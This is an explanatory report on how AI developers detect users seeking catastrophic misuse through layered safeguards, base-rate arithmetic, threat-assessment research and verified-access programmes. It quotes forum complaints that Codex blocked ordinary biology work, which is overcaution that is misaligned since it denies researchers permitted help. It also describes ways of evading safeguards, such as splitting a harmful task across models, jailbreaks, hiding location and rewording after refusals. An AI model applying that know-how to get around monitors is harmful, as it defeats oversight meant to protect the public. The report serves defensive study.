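# Detecting users who pursue catastrophic misuse of AI systems from their behaviour

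## What developers try to detect and what they can see

Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), forbid customers to use them to build weapons or attack computer networks, and they search their traffic for people who try. The most serious activity they look for is catastrophic misuse, which means deliberately using an AI system to work towards mass-casualty or comparably severe harm, chiefly by biological, chemical, nuclear or large-scale cyber means. Very few people attempt this, but many ask about related subjects for study, work or curiosity, and their questions can look much the same.

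Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that some queries look benign one at a time and show their meaning only together, so safety tests built around openly dangerous requests miss them. They introduce their work with a crime far smaller than catastrophic misuse. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. The explosion injured seven other people. He had earlier used ChatGPT to look for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. None of these queries is a request for bomb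 instructions, and target shooters ask similar things.

The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that some of the 22 questions police released dealt directly with acquiring and using explosive material. A reporter put all 22 to ChatGPT again and got detailed answers to 21. The model declined only the one about the ammunition needed to ensure a detonation. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought some of the answered material was clearly the sort a model should refuse to provide. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, doubted that the questions could have raised any flag before the explosion. The description by Brown and colleagues therefore fits some of the questions, while others were nearly concerning enough on their own to justify a flag. Livelsberger asked the questions the day before he rented the truck. If he asked them in one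 conversation, a check of that conversation alone would have covered the whole pattern.

That last condition matters because a session normally starts without the content of earlier ones. A session is one conversation or one agent run (a stretch in which the model carries out a task with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter). If someone spreads a project over ten sessions, the model normally handles each part with no record of the earlier parts.

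Many of the questions are also dual use, meaning that the answers can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) gives virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering as examples. OpenAI trains its models to give the general public high-level insight on these subjects but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. Working biologists need that detail too, so developers can infer little about a person from a request for it.

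Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI system than without it, and the size of the figure depends on what "without" means. Brown and colleagues compare a strong model that has safeguards with a weak one that has none. For a set of harmful tasks $T$ they write

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that an attacker completes with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. Anthropic used people and took the internet as its baseline. In a trial that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, describes, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' rubric, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Every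 participant's plan still contained critical failures, and Anthropic concedes that such scores are hard to translate into help for a real attacker over months. In the Las Vegas case the uplift was probably slight. OpenAI told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that ChatGPT had returned information already public on the internet, and Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technology at Arizona State University, saw nothing in the exchanges that Livelsberger could not have found elsewhere.

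### The layers of defence

Developers use several safeguards, each working with a different amount of information. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, lists them in order: refusals by the model, safety classifiers around it, offline detection, and threat disruption.

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse certain requests, and what it refuses depends mostly on the text of the current session. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (prompts designed to get round refusal training), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are for openly harmful requests. Refusal works much less well against task splitting, which papers call decomposition, where a harmful project is divided into requests that each look harmless. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the hard, harmful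 biology questions that Brown and colleagues asked it directly, but 48.3% of the smaller questions into which their method divided the same material.

The next layer is classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that label a message or conversation as acceptable or suspect in real time. Anthropic runs them on both the user's input and Claude's output, and they can stop an answer before it is complete. OpenAI's biology monitors also block responses that look unsafe, and each block triggers an automated review, followed by human review if necessary. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Because the user is waiting, every real-time check has to be fast and use little computation.

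Monitoring stored conversations avoids that constraint. Anthropic gave this as its reason for offline monitoring in May 2025, noting that a slower classifier can outperform a real-time one. By the February 2026 report, the company had "de-emphasized" the measure for chemical and biological weapons because it had not proved actionable enough to prioritise. But Anthropic had mainly wanted to discover which jailbreaks were in circulation, and monitoring can fail at that and still help find dangerous users. OpenAI still listed offline detection among its layers in September 2026. The drawback is delay, since the user already has the answer by the time a stored conversation is flagged.

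Finally, developers investigate accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who assess a flagged conversation alongside the surrounding exchange and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, and who refer a limited subset of cases for deeper investigation. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber parts of its usage policy. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its Threat Intelligence team. The team's cases extend beyond hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including biological misuse.

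By default, refusals and real-time classifiers work on one session. Offline monitoring looks across sessions only if the developer links a user's stored conversations, and human investigators are the people most likely to read a user's history. OpenAI has recently started to use that history in the earlier layers too. Astra refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk, and the company has widened the context of its monitoring for those users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines safety signals from several conversations, although the tests reported there concern self-harm and violence rather than weapons of mass destruction. These measures are steps towards a stateful monitor, which keeps evidence about a user from one session to the next. However, the cyber measures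 apply only after something has marked an account as high risk, and a careful user whose every session looks ordinary may never be flagged.

These safeguards protect only the traffic that passes through them, and a classifier's measured success rate doesn't cover conversations it never screens. Anthropic deliberately exempts some customers from its real-time biological classifiers after vetting them by hand, including one large life-sciences company that can use up to 10,000 exemptions. It also left a much larger gap in coverage by accident. The company's August 2026 risk report disclosed that contractors' conversations had run for eleven months without the biological classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that this involved roughly 50,000 people and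 happened because the traffic was flagged as "internal use".

### What a developer can and cannot observe

A company that hosts a model on its own servers receives every prompt and generates every output. When the model acts as an agent, the company can also record its tool calls, which are the instructions the model uses to run code, search the web or operate other software. The company also has registration details, payment data for paying customers, network addresses, and the time of each request. Together, these records show when a user works and how often they return to a subject. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the tools the company applies to content: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material. OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders, which can contain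 facts that its logs do not.

The share of a harmful project that appears in these records depends on the kind of harm. When someone runs a cyberattack through an AI agent, the tool calls may record much of the attack. In a biological project, someone must obtain materials and handle them in a laboratory, and the developer sees none of that work unless the user asks the AI about it.

Developers also cannot see what a user does with other AI systems. Brown and colleagues model an attacker who runs a weak AI system without safeguards on their own computer. The local system divides the task, the attacker sends only the harmless-looking pieces to a strong commercial model, and the local system combines the answers. The commercial developer never sees the harmful question or the finished answer, because both stay on the attacker's machine. An attacker could also split the pieces among several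 companies, so that each receives only some of them.

Developers may also be unable to see a user's aims. Livelsberger explained his in letters and in notes on his phone, which police read after his death. Fortune reports that he called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country and wrote of relieving himself of the burden of lives he had taken. None of this appeared in his reported ChatGPT questions. OpenAI keeps its criteria for contacting the police flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing in a conversation. Developers also normally have no record of a virologist's laboratory approval, or of a security tester's contract with the firm whose network the tester is probing, so the facts that would clear a user can be as hard to see as the facts that would incriminate one. Telling innocent users from dangerous ones on such evidence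 is the hardest part of reviewing a flagged account.

### Measuring a detector

No detector is perfect, so developers need a way to express how often one errs. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 users are dangerous, and a detector flags 8 of those 10 along with 99 of the other users.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Legitimate users | 99 | 891 | 990 |
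| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all users who are pursuing catastrophic misuse, in this example 10 in 1,000, or 1%. That figure keeps the arithmetic easy, but the share among users of a popular chatbot must be far smaller. Recall is the share of dangerous users whom the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate users whom it flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged users who are dangerous, here 8 of 107, or about 7.5%.

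People often confuse the last two. In this table the false-positive rate is 10%, but more than nine flags in ten are wrong, rather than one in ten, because legitimate users outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, since this detector classifies 899 of the 1,000 users correctly and one that never flagged anybody would classify 990 correctly.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears among dangerous users than among legitimate ones. It can be calculated for a single warning sign or for a whole detector. For the detector's flag, the ratio is 80% divided by 10%, which is 8. Multiplying the odds that a user is dangerous before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds before the flag are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99, so the odds after it are 8 to 99, matching the 8 dangerous and 99 legitimate users in the flagged column.

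All these figures depend on whether the developer counts messages or users, and an error rate per message cannot be used as an error rate per user. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. If the errors are independent, a legitimate user who sends 500 messages has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag ($1 - 0.999^{500}$). The errors are probably not independent, because a classifier that wrongly flags one virology question is likely to wrongly flag the next. False flags would then fall mostly on researchers in dual-use fields, and most other users would never get one.

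With real data, nobody can fill in the whole table. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned belong in the flagged column, but they cover every kind of cyber violation the company acted on, and most of the violations were presumably far from catastrophic. To calculate recall from that number, Anthropic would also need to know how many dangerous users it missed.

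## Judging users by who they are or by what they do over time

A developer can look for dangerous users in two ways. Profile-based detection judges a user by relatively fixed attributes such as identity, location, affiliation or credentials. Behaviour-over-time detection judges a user by what they ask for, obtain and do across many sessions. A virologist at a national laboratory and an anonymous user with a free account differ in profile from the day they register, but if both spend a month asking how to keep cell cultures alive, their behaviour is almost the same.

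The main argument for profiles is that a developer can check who someone is before they send a message, and can withhold the riskiest help until the check is complete. Behaviour provides evidence only after the user has asked for something, when the model may already have answered. If a detector needs five suspicious sessions to flag someone, a dangerous user gets five sessions of help. Profiles can also include facts that conversations lack, such as a laboratory's approval of an experiment, because a developer can ask the laboratory to vouch for its staff.

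One reason to judge users by their behaviour is that some dangerous people would pass any check on who they are. The US Department of Justice concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists dispute the conclusion, but if it is right, his credentials gave him access to the material. Checks on identity and credentials can also miss a change in intentions, because a scientist who turns to harm after twenty years of honest work has the same profile as before. Behaviour can also count in a user's favour. If someone from a country under sanctions spends a year asking about crop genetics, those questions are better evidence of their purposes than their passport is.

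In a 2025 report on malicious use, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI said it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions" so that it can stop threats without disrupting everyday users. It reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, and the new cases involved scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns. A network of accounts leaves traces of coordination that a lone person planning a biological attack would not. OpenAI was also contrasting patterns with single exchanges, and it did not rule out judging users by who they are. It described some of the same accounts by who was behind them, including a crime group reportedly based in Cambodia and users with links to the Chinese government.

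### The Secret Service studies

Threat assessors have faced this choice for decades. They judge from a person's behaviour whether that person is moving towards violence. The US Secret Service pioneered this practice to protect presidents and other officials. In its Exceptional Case Study Project, Fein and Vossekuil (1999) examined all 83 people known to have attacked, or approached to attack, a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949. Fein and Vossekuil (2000), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, a guide for police, count 74 attacks and near-lethal approaches up to 1996. Sixty-seven of the 83 acted alone.

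The researchers looked for traits that the attackers shared and found no combination that would identify one. The attackers' ages ran from 16 to 73. Almost half had attended college or graduate school, few had ever been arrested for a violent crime, and only half had a history of physical violence. "There is no profile of an American assassin," Fein and Vossekuil wrote. Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin* quotes that line and notes that Jared Lee Loughner, who carried out the 2011 shooting in Tucson, looked fairly typical of the 83. Loughner was a white man who had never married and was unemployed. Of the 83, 71 were male, 63 were white, 41 had never married and about half were unemployed when they attacked.

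Both claims can be true. Men make up about half of the population and 86% of the attackers, so being male has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. That difference is real but useless for finding one assassin among well over a hundred million men. Fein and Vossekuil's denial makes most sense as a claim that no profile is narrow enough to act on.

They were more hopeful about behaviour. *Preventing Assassination*, the project's 1997 report, describes attacks as the result of a process of thinking and behaviour that others can discern. Attackers used a range of planning strategies, behaved quite rationally most of the time and generally let other people know what they intended. More than 40% had taken an interest in assassination before they approached their targets. In 2002 the Secret Service and the US Department of Education published a similar study, the Safe School Initiative, of 37 school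 attacks by 41 attackers. It also found no useful profile, but it found that attackers usually planned and prepared.

Both projects studied only people who had attacked or come close. Such a sample can show what share of attackers displayed a sign, but calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the share of non-attackers who display it. For demographic attributes, that share can be taken from the census, which is how one can work out the ratio of 1.7 for being male. But no census counts the people who read obsessively about assassins, or who tell a friend that a senator deserves to die. The Secret Service studies are therefore stronger evidence against using profiles than for using behaviour. The uncounted group must be large, because Fein and Vossekuil report that officials in the United States deal every year with thousands of people who show an inappropriate or unusual interest in a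 public figure, while the 74 attacks and near-attacks average about one and a half a year.

### Studies with comparison groups

Later researchers compared attackers with people who had caused concern but not attacked. Several used the TRAP-18 (Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol), psychologist J. Reid Meloy's 18-item checklist for assessing people who might commit terrorism. Eight items are warning behaviours, which describe what the person is currently doing. The other ten, which Meloy calls distal characteristics, take longer to develop and include personal grievance and mental disorder. These come closer to describing who the person is, though they are not fixed attributes like nationality, so comparing the two sets gives a rough test of whether it works better to judge people by who they are or by what they do. *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues,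 2026) summarises the results, including Goodwill and Meloy's (2019) finding that the warning behaviours appeared to separate attackers from non-attackers better than the distal characteristics did.

Some of the behaviours were more closely associated with violence than others. Meloy and colleagues (2019) found four of the eight more often among terrorist attackers than among nonviolent people of concern. These included "pathway behaviour", the field's name for research, planning or preparation for an attack. Two further studies, of Islamist terrorists in Germany and of American "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority, also linked pathway behaviour to violence. But their results conflicted on first-time aggression and on a sudden burst of activity, which went with violence in one study and with its absence in the other. The attackers in Meloy and colleagues' study had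 made direct threats less often than the nonviolent group, so a developer who waited for a user to state a violent aim could miss the most serious cases.

Almond and colleagues' own study is larger and gives full counts. They used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to recruit people in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened someone with violence between 2015 and 2020. After they dropped 88 people who answered a check question inconsistently, 257 remained. Of these, 133 said they had gone on to commit or attempt physical violence, and 124 said they had not. Each ratio below is one group's share divided by the other's. A few respondents skipped an item, which barely changes the figures.

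| Warning behaviour | Violent (133) | Not violent (124) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway: research, planning or preparation | 91 (68%) | 23 (19%) | 3.7 |
| Fixation on a person or cause | 89 (67%) | 38 (31%) | 2.2 |
| Identification with attackers or soldiers | 82 (62%) | 20 (16%) | 3.8 |
| Novel aggression: a first, unrelated violent act | 83 (62%) | 19 (15%) | 4.1 |
| Energy burst: more activity around the target | 86 (65%) | 21 (17%) | 3.8 |
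| Leakage: telling a third party | 81 (61%) | 17 (14%) | 4.4 |
| Last resort: growing desperation | 81 (61%) | 23 (19%) | 3.3 |
| Direct threat to the target | 111 (83%) | 91 (73%) | 1.1 |

Preparation was nearly four times as common among those who became violent, which makes it useful but far from decisive evidence. Multiplying the eight ratios together would give a combined ratio of more than 7,000, but this would overstate the evidence because the behaviours tend to occur in the same people and so provide overlapping information. In Almond and colleagues' statistical model, pathway behaviour on its own was associated with about 11 times the odds of violence. That figure fell to about 4 once the model also included energy burst and novel aggression.

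Some of the participants' personal attributes differed between the groups as much as some behaviours did. Men made up 65% of each group, but 38% of the violent group held a graduate degree, against 16% of the nonviolent group. That ratio of 2.4 is higher than the ratio for fixation. The violent group also included 33 Black participants and the nonviolent group 9, a ratio of 3.4. A graduate degree is unlikely to make people violent, and these gaps may reflect who signs up for paid surveys and who admits to violence in them. If a developer trained a detector on such data without excluding race, being Black would raise a user's risk score nearly as much as preparing an attack, based on 42 people from one website. The behavioural ratios come from the same survey and could have similar flaws. Each rests on a single question about the past, and people who did become violent may remember their preparations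 differently. The survey also defined violence broadly, from pushing and spitting to homicide, which 24 participants said they had committed or attempted.

The chance that someone showing a warning sign is dangerous also depends on how common violence is in the group being assessed. Everyone in the survey had already threatened somebody, and more than half became violent, so 91 of the 114 people who reported pathway behaviour (80%) went on to violence. If one user in 100,000 were dangerous, a user showing a sign with the same ratio of 3.7 would have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of being dangerous. Allely and Wicks (2022) reviewed studies of the TRAP-18 and think it is probably impossible to predict individual attacks accurately because attacks are so rare. They still think attacks can be prevented if assessors focus on factual behaviour and then manage the people they are worried about.

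Pathway behaviour is also the sign that AI companies are best placed to record, because people use chatbots for research and planning. But the studies cover assaults, shootings and terrorist attacks, where preparation often has few innocent explanations. Much of the preparation for a biological attack would look like ordinary laboratory work, so pathway behaviour could be less useful for distinguishing attackers from legitimate users.

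### What a credential adds

Suppose a developer has 100 million legitimate users, 200,000 of whom have training in virology, and 10 users who are pursuing a biological weapon, 2 of whom have that training. These numbers are invented, and they may make virology training look more suspicious than it is.

| Group | Dangerous | Legitimate | Odds that a member is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 100 million | 1 to 10 million |
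| Trained in virology | 2 | 200,000 | 1 to 100,000 |
| Trained, and asks for detailed laboratory help | 2 | 180,000 | 1 to 90,000 |
| Untrained, and asks for detailed laboratory help | 8 | 120,000 | 1 to 15,000 |

Virology training is 100 times as common among the dangerous users (20%) as among the legitimate ones (0.2%). Even so, a developer who investigated every virologist would examine 100,000 legitimate users for each dangerous one, and would miss eight of the ten dangerous users.

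The last two rows include only people who ask for detailed laboratory help. Most of the legitimate users in that group are virologists, so training in virology makes a user less suspicious, by a factor of six compared with someone untrained. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether the training is a warning sign or a reassurance and both be reading their data correctly, because they are comparing different groups of users.

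The same arithmetic applies to nationality. If a developer closely monitored everyone from a given country, practically all of those people would be innocent, and they could do nothing to clear themselves, since nobody can change where they were born. Virologists at least chose their field, though they too could lose a week's work to an investigation. Judging users by behaviour is still unfair to some fields, because a virologist's ordinary questions look more alarming than a historian's, but it lets the developer take account of what that virologist has asked before.

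### Using profiles to grant access

Developers can also treat a user's profile as a reason to trust them. Under verified access, users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked face fewer restrictions, while everyone else keeps the more cautious model. These checks resemble the ones banks make under "know your customer" rules to establish who holds an account. In June 2025 OpenAI said it was working on rules to give vetted institutions "maximally helpful" models for biology, while keeping a cautious default for the public.

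A profile can be much less accurate and still be useful if a developer uses it to grant access rather than to identify suspects. An innocent person who lacks the required credential gets a less helpful model but faces no accusation, whereas treating a credential as grounds for suspicion puts an innocent person under investigation with each mistake. The drawback of using credentials to grant access is that the two dangerous virologists in the table above would receive the most capable help.

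By late 2026 OpenAI ran several such programmes for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general-purpose models. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out who may use GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models specialised for the life sciences. A July 2026 version of the application form, *Request access*, offered eligible institutions only a single limited preview. OpenAI has since divided access into two tiers, Discovery and Research.

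| Programme | Who can apply | What OpenAI checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, and a purpose that fits the institution's mission | General-purpose models for the biology work named in the application |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | The organisation, its research and its intended use | An older Rosalind model for reading literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments |
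| Rosalind Research | The same organisations | A further review, even for those with Discovery approval | Newer and older Research models for frontier biological work |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities, through the lead scientist | Separate eligibility and verification rules | GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT and in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), without programming access |

OpenAI also sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers who build defensive tools, such as those for modelling epidemics (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

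All these programmes approve an organisation or a laboratory, and approval does not automatically extend to everyone in it. In Enterprise workspaces, the GPT-Rosalind setting should stay off for ordinary members, and an owner has to turn it on for approved users. Approval for one university department does not cover people in another just because they have a university email address. OpenAI cannot know every employee, so it leaves part of the supervision to the customer. Under the Trusted Access terms, OpenAI asks an organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. The organisation must also report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

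Anthropic's exemptions from its biological classifiers are also a form of verified access, and OpenAI already varies Astra's cyber refusals by account. Checking a customer once probably achieves less in cyber than in biology, because a virology laboratory may have the same purpose for years, while a security tester needs new permission from each client. A developer who has verified the tester's name and employer doesn't know whether the current target agreed to the test.

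### Researchers outside the programmes

Scientists without an approved institution complain that these programmes shut them out. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone who has subscribed for about three years says Codex stopped partway through a night's work and showed a notice that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access. The writer fears that selected institutions will get useful tools while scientists in Brazil and elsewhere, who already have less equipment and computing power, get blanket refusals.

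Another contributor, who claims to be a virologist in Taiwan, pays for a personal account because their university has no budget for an institutional one. The system blocked this person's question about whether the acidity inside cells changes during an enterovirus infection. Someone who only wanted a finished manuscript proofread had tried to register as an individual researcher, without success. In a second thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user reports getting the same notice when debugging code or summarising results, and suspects that Trusted Access is open only to users in the United States or is unavailable to individuals.

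These are anonymous posts by annoyed customers, and OpenAI has no easy way to tell whether the self-described virologist in Taiwan really is a virologist. Still, OpenAI's own rules support much of the complaint. The published terms for Trusted Access do not restrict it to the United States, and an organisation can apply without an existing contract. But the person applying must have authority to act for the organisation, and most organisations must agree to cover claims against OpenAI arising from use that breaches the terms. A laboratory of four people may not have the lawyers and security staff that a pharmaceutical company has for this. The Academic Plan removes some of these obstacles, but only for laboratories at US universities.

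In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a page about another scheme for institutions, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. It defends the policy as a conservative choice that puts safety first in dual-use cases. Before granting access, it considers an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed dual-use answers, but the model still blocks anything associated with weapons. OpenAI's defence explains why it is cautious with unknown users, but not why a competent scientist without a participating institution should have no way to become a known one.

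A contributor to the first thread, who says they are an immunology PhD student in the United States, proposes that OpenAI verify individuals every year through a background check, transcripts or grant numbers, an automatic search for their publications, and a questionnaire. This would help people whose employers will not apply. It would also favour established scientists over beginners, and the student admits that background checks are easy for US citizens and apologises to colleagues abroad. Individually verified users would also lack institutional supervision, since no colleague would have a duty to report misuse within a day. A developer could compensate by giving these users fewer capabilities and monitoring them more closely.

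### Combining the two

A profile and a history of behaviour can enter the same calculation. Write $D$ for a dangerous user, $L$ for a legitimate one, $A$ for the user's attributes and $B$ for their behaviour. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid A, B)}{P(L \mid A, B)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(A \mid L)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, D)}{P(B \mid A, L)}.$$

The first term on the right is the odds that a user is dangerous before the developer knows anything about them, and the second is the likelihood ratio of the profile. The last term measures how much more often dangerous users behave this way than legitimate users with the same profile. In the invented example, 90% of legitimate virologists ask for detailed laboratory help, so a virologist's request has a ratio of only about 1.1. Only about one in a thousand of the other legitimate users asks for such help, so the same request from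 an untrained person has a ratio of about 830. Even then, the odds of danger are only 1 to 15,000, so a developer needs evidence from many more requests, which can be gathered with methods that score a user's whole history.

A provider can use a user's profile to decide what access to grant at first, and the user's later behaviour to decide whether to continue it. OpenAI's programmes already work partly this way. The company monitors users in the Discovery tier more strictly than those in the Research tier, who have passed a further review. It also reserves the right to require new documents from a Trusted Access customer or to suspend their access.

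The arrangement fails if developers stop monitoring people once they have approved them. This happened when Anthropic accidentally left a gap in coverage for its contractors, whose "internal use" label in effect served as a trusted profile. Verified access should make monitoring easier, because applicants must state a purpose that the developer can compare with their later requests. If a laboratory approved for diabetes research starts asking about respiratory viruses, the developer can notice a change that would not stand out from an anonymous account. Laboratories do change subject, usually because they have won a new grant, and a developer that knows whom it approved can ask them about it.

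## Choosing the warning signs to look for

A developer can choose warning signs by working backwards from the feared outcome. The developer names the actor and the harm, lists the stages the actor would have to go through, and asks what traces each stage would leave in the logs. It then asks how often legitimate users leave the same traces, because a trace that is common among them is little use as a warning sign.

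The warning signs to look for depend on the actor, because people with different skills ask for different things. A novice who wants to copy a known biological weapon needs the basics explained, while a professional team is more likely to want help analysing data. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic says it designed its biological classifier to stop novices from acquiring known weapons. The classifier therefore hardly interfered with two researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to work on new toxins, though Anthropic does not claim that either intended harm.

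For cyberattacks, developers can take the stages from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the non-profit MITRE maintains. It groups techniques under 14 broader tactics, from reconnaissance to the final damage. The table below applies a much simplified version to a criminal group that wants to shut down a hospital's network.

| Stage | Trace in the logs | Legitimate users who leave the same trace |
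|---|---|---|
| Studying the hospital | Searches for its staff, suppliers and software | Job applicants, sales staff, journalists |
| Preparing tools | Requests to write or change malicious code | Students, security researchers, antivirus companies |
| Getting in | Tool calls aimed at the hospital's systems | Security testers whom the hospital has hired |
| Moving through the network | Use of one machine to reach others | The same testers, and the hospital's own administrators |
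| Causing damage | Commands that disable systems or destroy data | A few administrators retiring old machines |

The signs in the lower rows are more specific (they have higher likelihood ratios) because fewer legitimate users leave them. Many attackers would request malicious code, but so would many students, so that sign is common but not specific. The more specific signs also appear later. A developer that waited for the sign in the last row would raise few false alarms, but the hospital might already have lost its systems.

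### Four kinds of sign

Sensitive subject matter is the easiest sign to detect and the least specific. It includes questions about dangerous pathogens, toxins or malicious software, which students and researchers ask as part of their work. OpenAI similarly accepts that people may ask neutral questions about violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons. In the invented example of the virologists, all ten dangerous users asked for detailed laboratory help, and so did 300,000 legitimate ones. A developer can use subject matter to choose which histories to examine, but not to decide whom to suspect. Nor can a developer clear a user because their subjects are dull. Anthropic banned a Russia-based procurement manager who used Claude to obtain goods for military customers through price requests, tender documents and supplier searches that each looked mundane.

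A more informative sign is a shift from understanding to execution. The user stops asking how something works and starts asking how to make it work with particular equipment, against a particular target or by a particular date. This resembles the pathway behaviour that threat assessors look for. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, while hiding what the software was for. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude to work out why it had failed. Few people need to diagnose a failed rocket launch, so the sign was quite specific in this case. It is less specific in biology, where doctoral students routinely progress from reading papers to troubleshooting experiments.

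Some users persist after the model refuses them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends measuring how similar in meaning a user's rejected prompts are, and treats a run of near-duplicates as a strong indicator that the user is trying to get round the safeguards. It also recommends tracking rapid shifts within a session, such as from harmless questions to running code or reaching sensitive data. Near-duplicates are weaker evidence when the model often refuses people wrongly. The self-described virologist in Taiwan whose question about enteroviruses was blocked would naturally try rewording it. If a developer tightens its biological classifier, thousands of honest biologists may look persistent the next day. The changes between attempts are probably a more specific sign of misuse than the number of attempts. A scientist might add details of the experiment,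 but it is harder to find an innocent explanation for a user who claims to be a nurse in one attempt and a novelist in the next.

The last kind of warning sign is concealment of location or purpose. Many of the groups in Anthropic's report used VPNs or resellers to reach Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. But people in those countries also do this to get help with ordinary work, and some users appear to hide their location without knowing it. For example, Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Those customers thought they were using Kimi. A hidden location is therefore common and mainly shows that someone wanted access.

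Not stating a purpose is also common, since most people never explain why they are asking. Contradictory accounts of the purpose are a more specific warning sign. The Russia-based procurement manager had Claude draft emails that presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, and briefings for a director that described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. Together, the emails and briefings are stronger evidence than either would be alone.

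An open statement of harmful intent would be more specific than most of these signs, but the most capable users are the least likely to make one. Anthropic says overt malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Isak and Dressman (2026) point out in *Magnet* that a user can easily reframe a stated intent, and that harmless-looking pieces of a project become revealing only when viewed together.

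### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

The largest published attempt to identify the signs that mark the more dangerous users concerns cyberattacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the attackers' methods. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 of its tactics.

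Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The user accounted for up to 35 points, based on factors including how clear their intent was, how skilled Claude judged them to be and how they tried to evade detection. Up to 35 more points reflected how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface was, and the last 30 reflected actual or potential consequences. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them so that a zero in one would not erase the others. Someone who wrote working malware could therefore score highly even if Anthropic knew of no victim. An inexperienced user who produced a dangerous program by accident could also score highly, so a high score does not always indicate harmful intent.

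Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 560 of them (67.3%) used AI to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was as good a marker of high risk. The scoring gives such techniques the highest weight, which may explain part of the gap.

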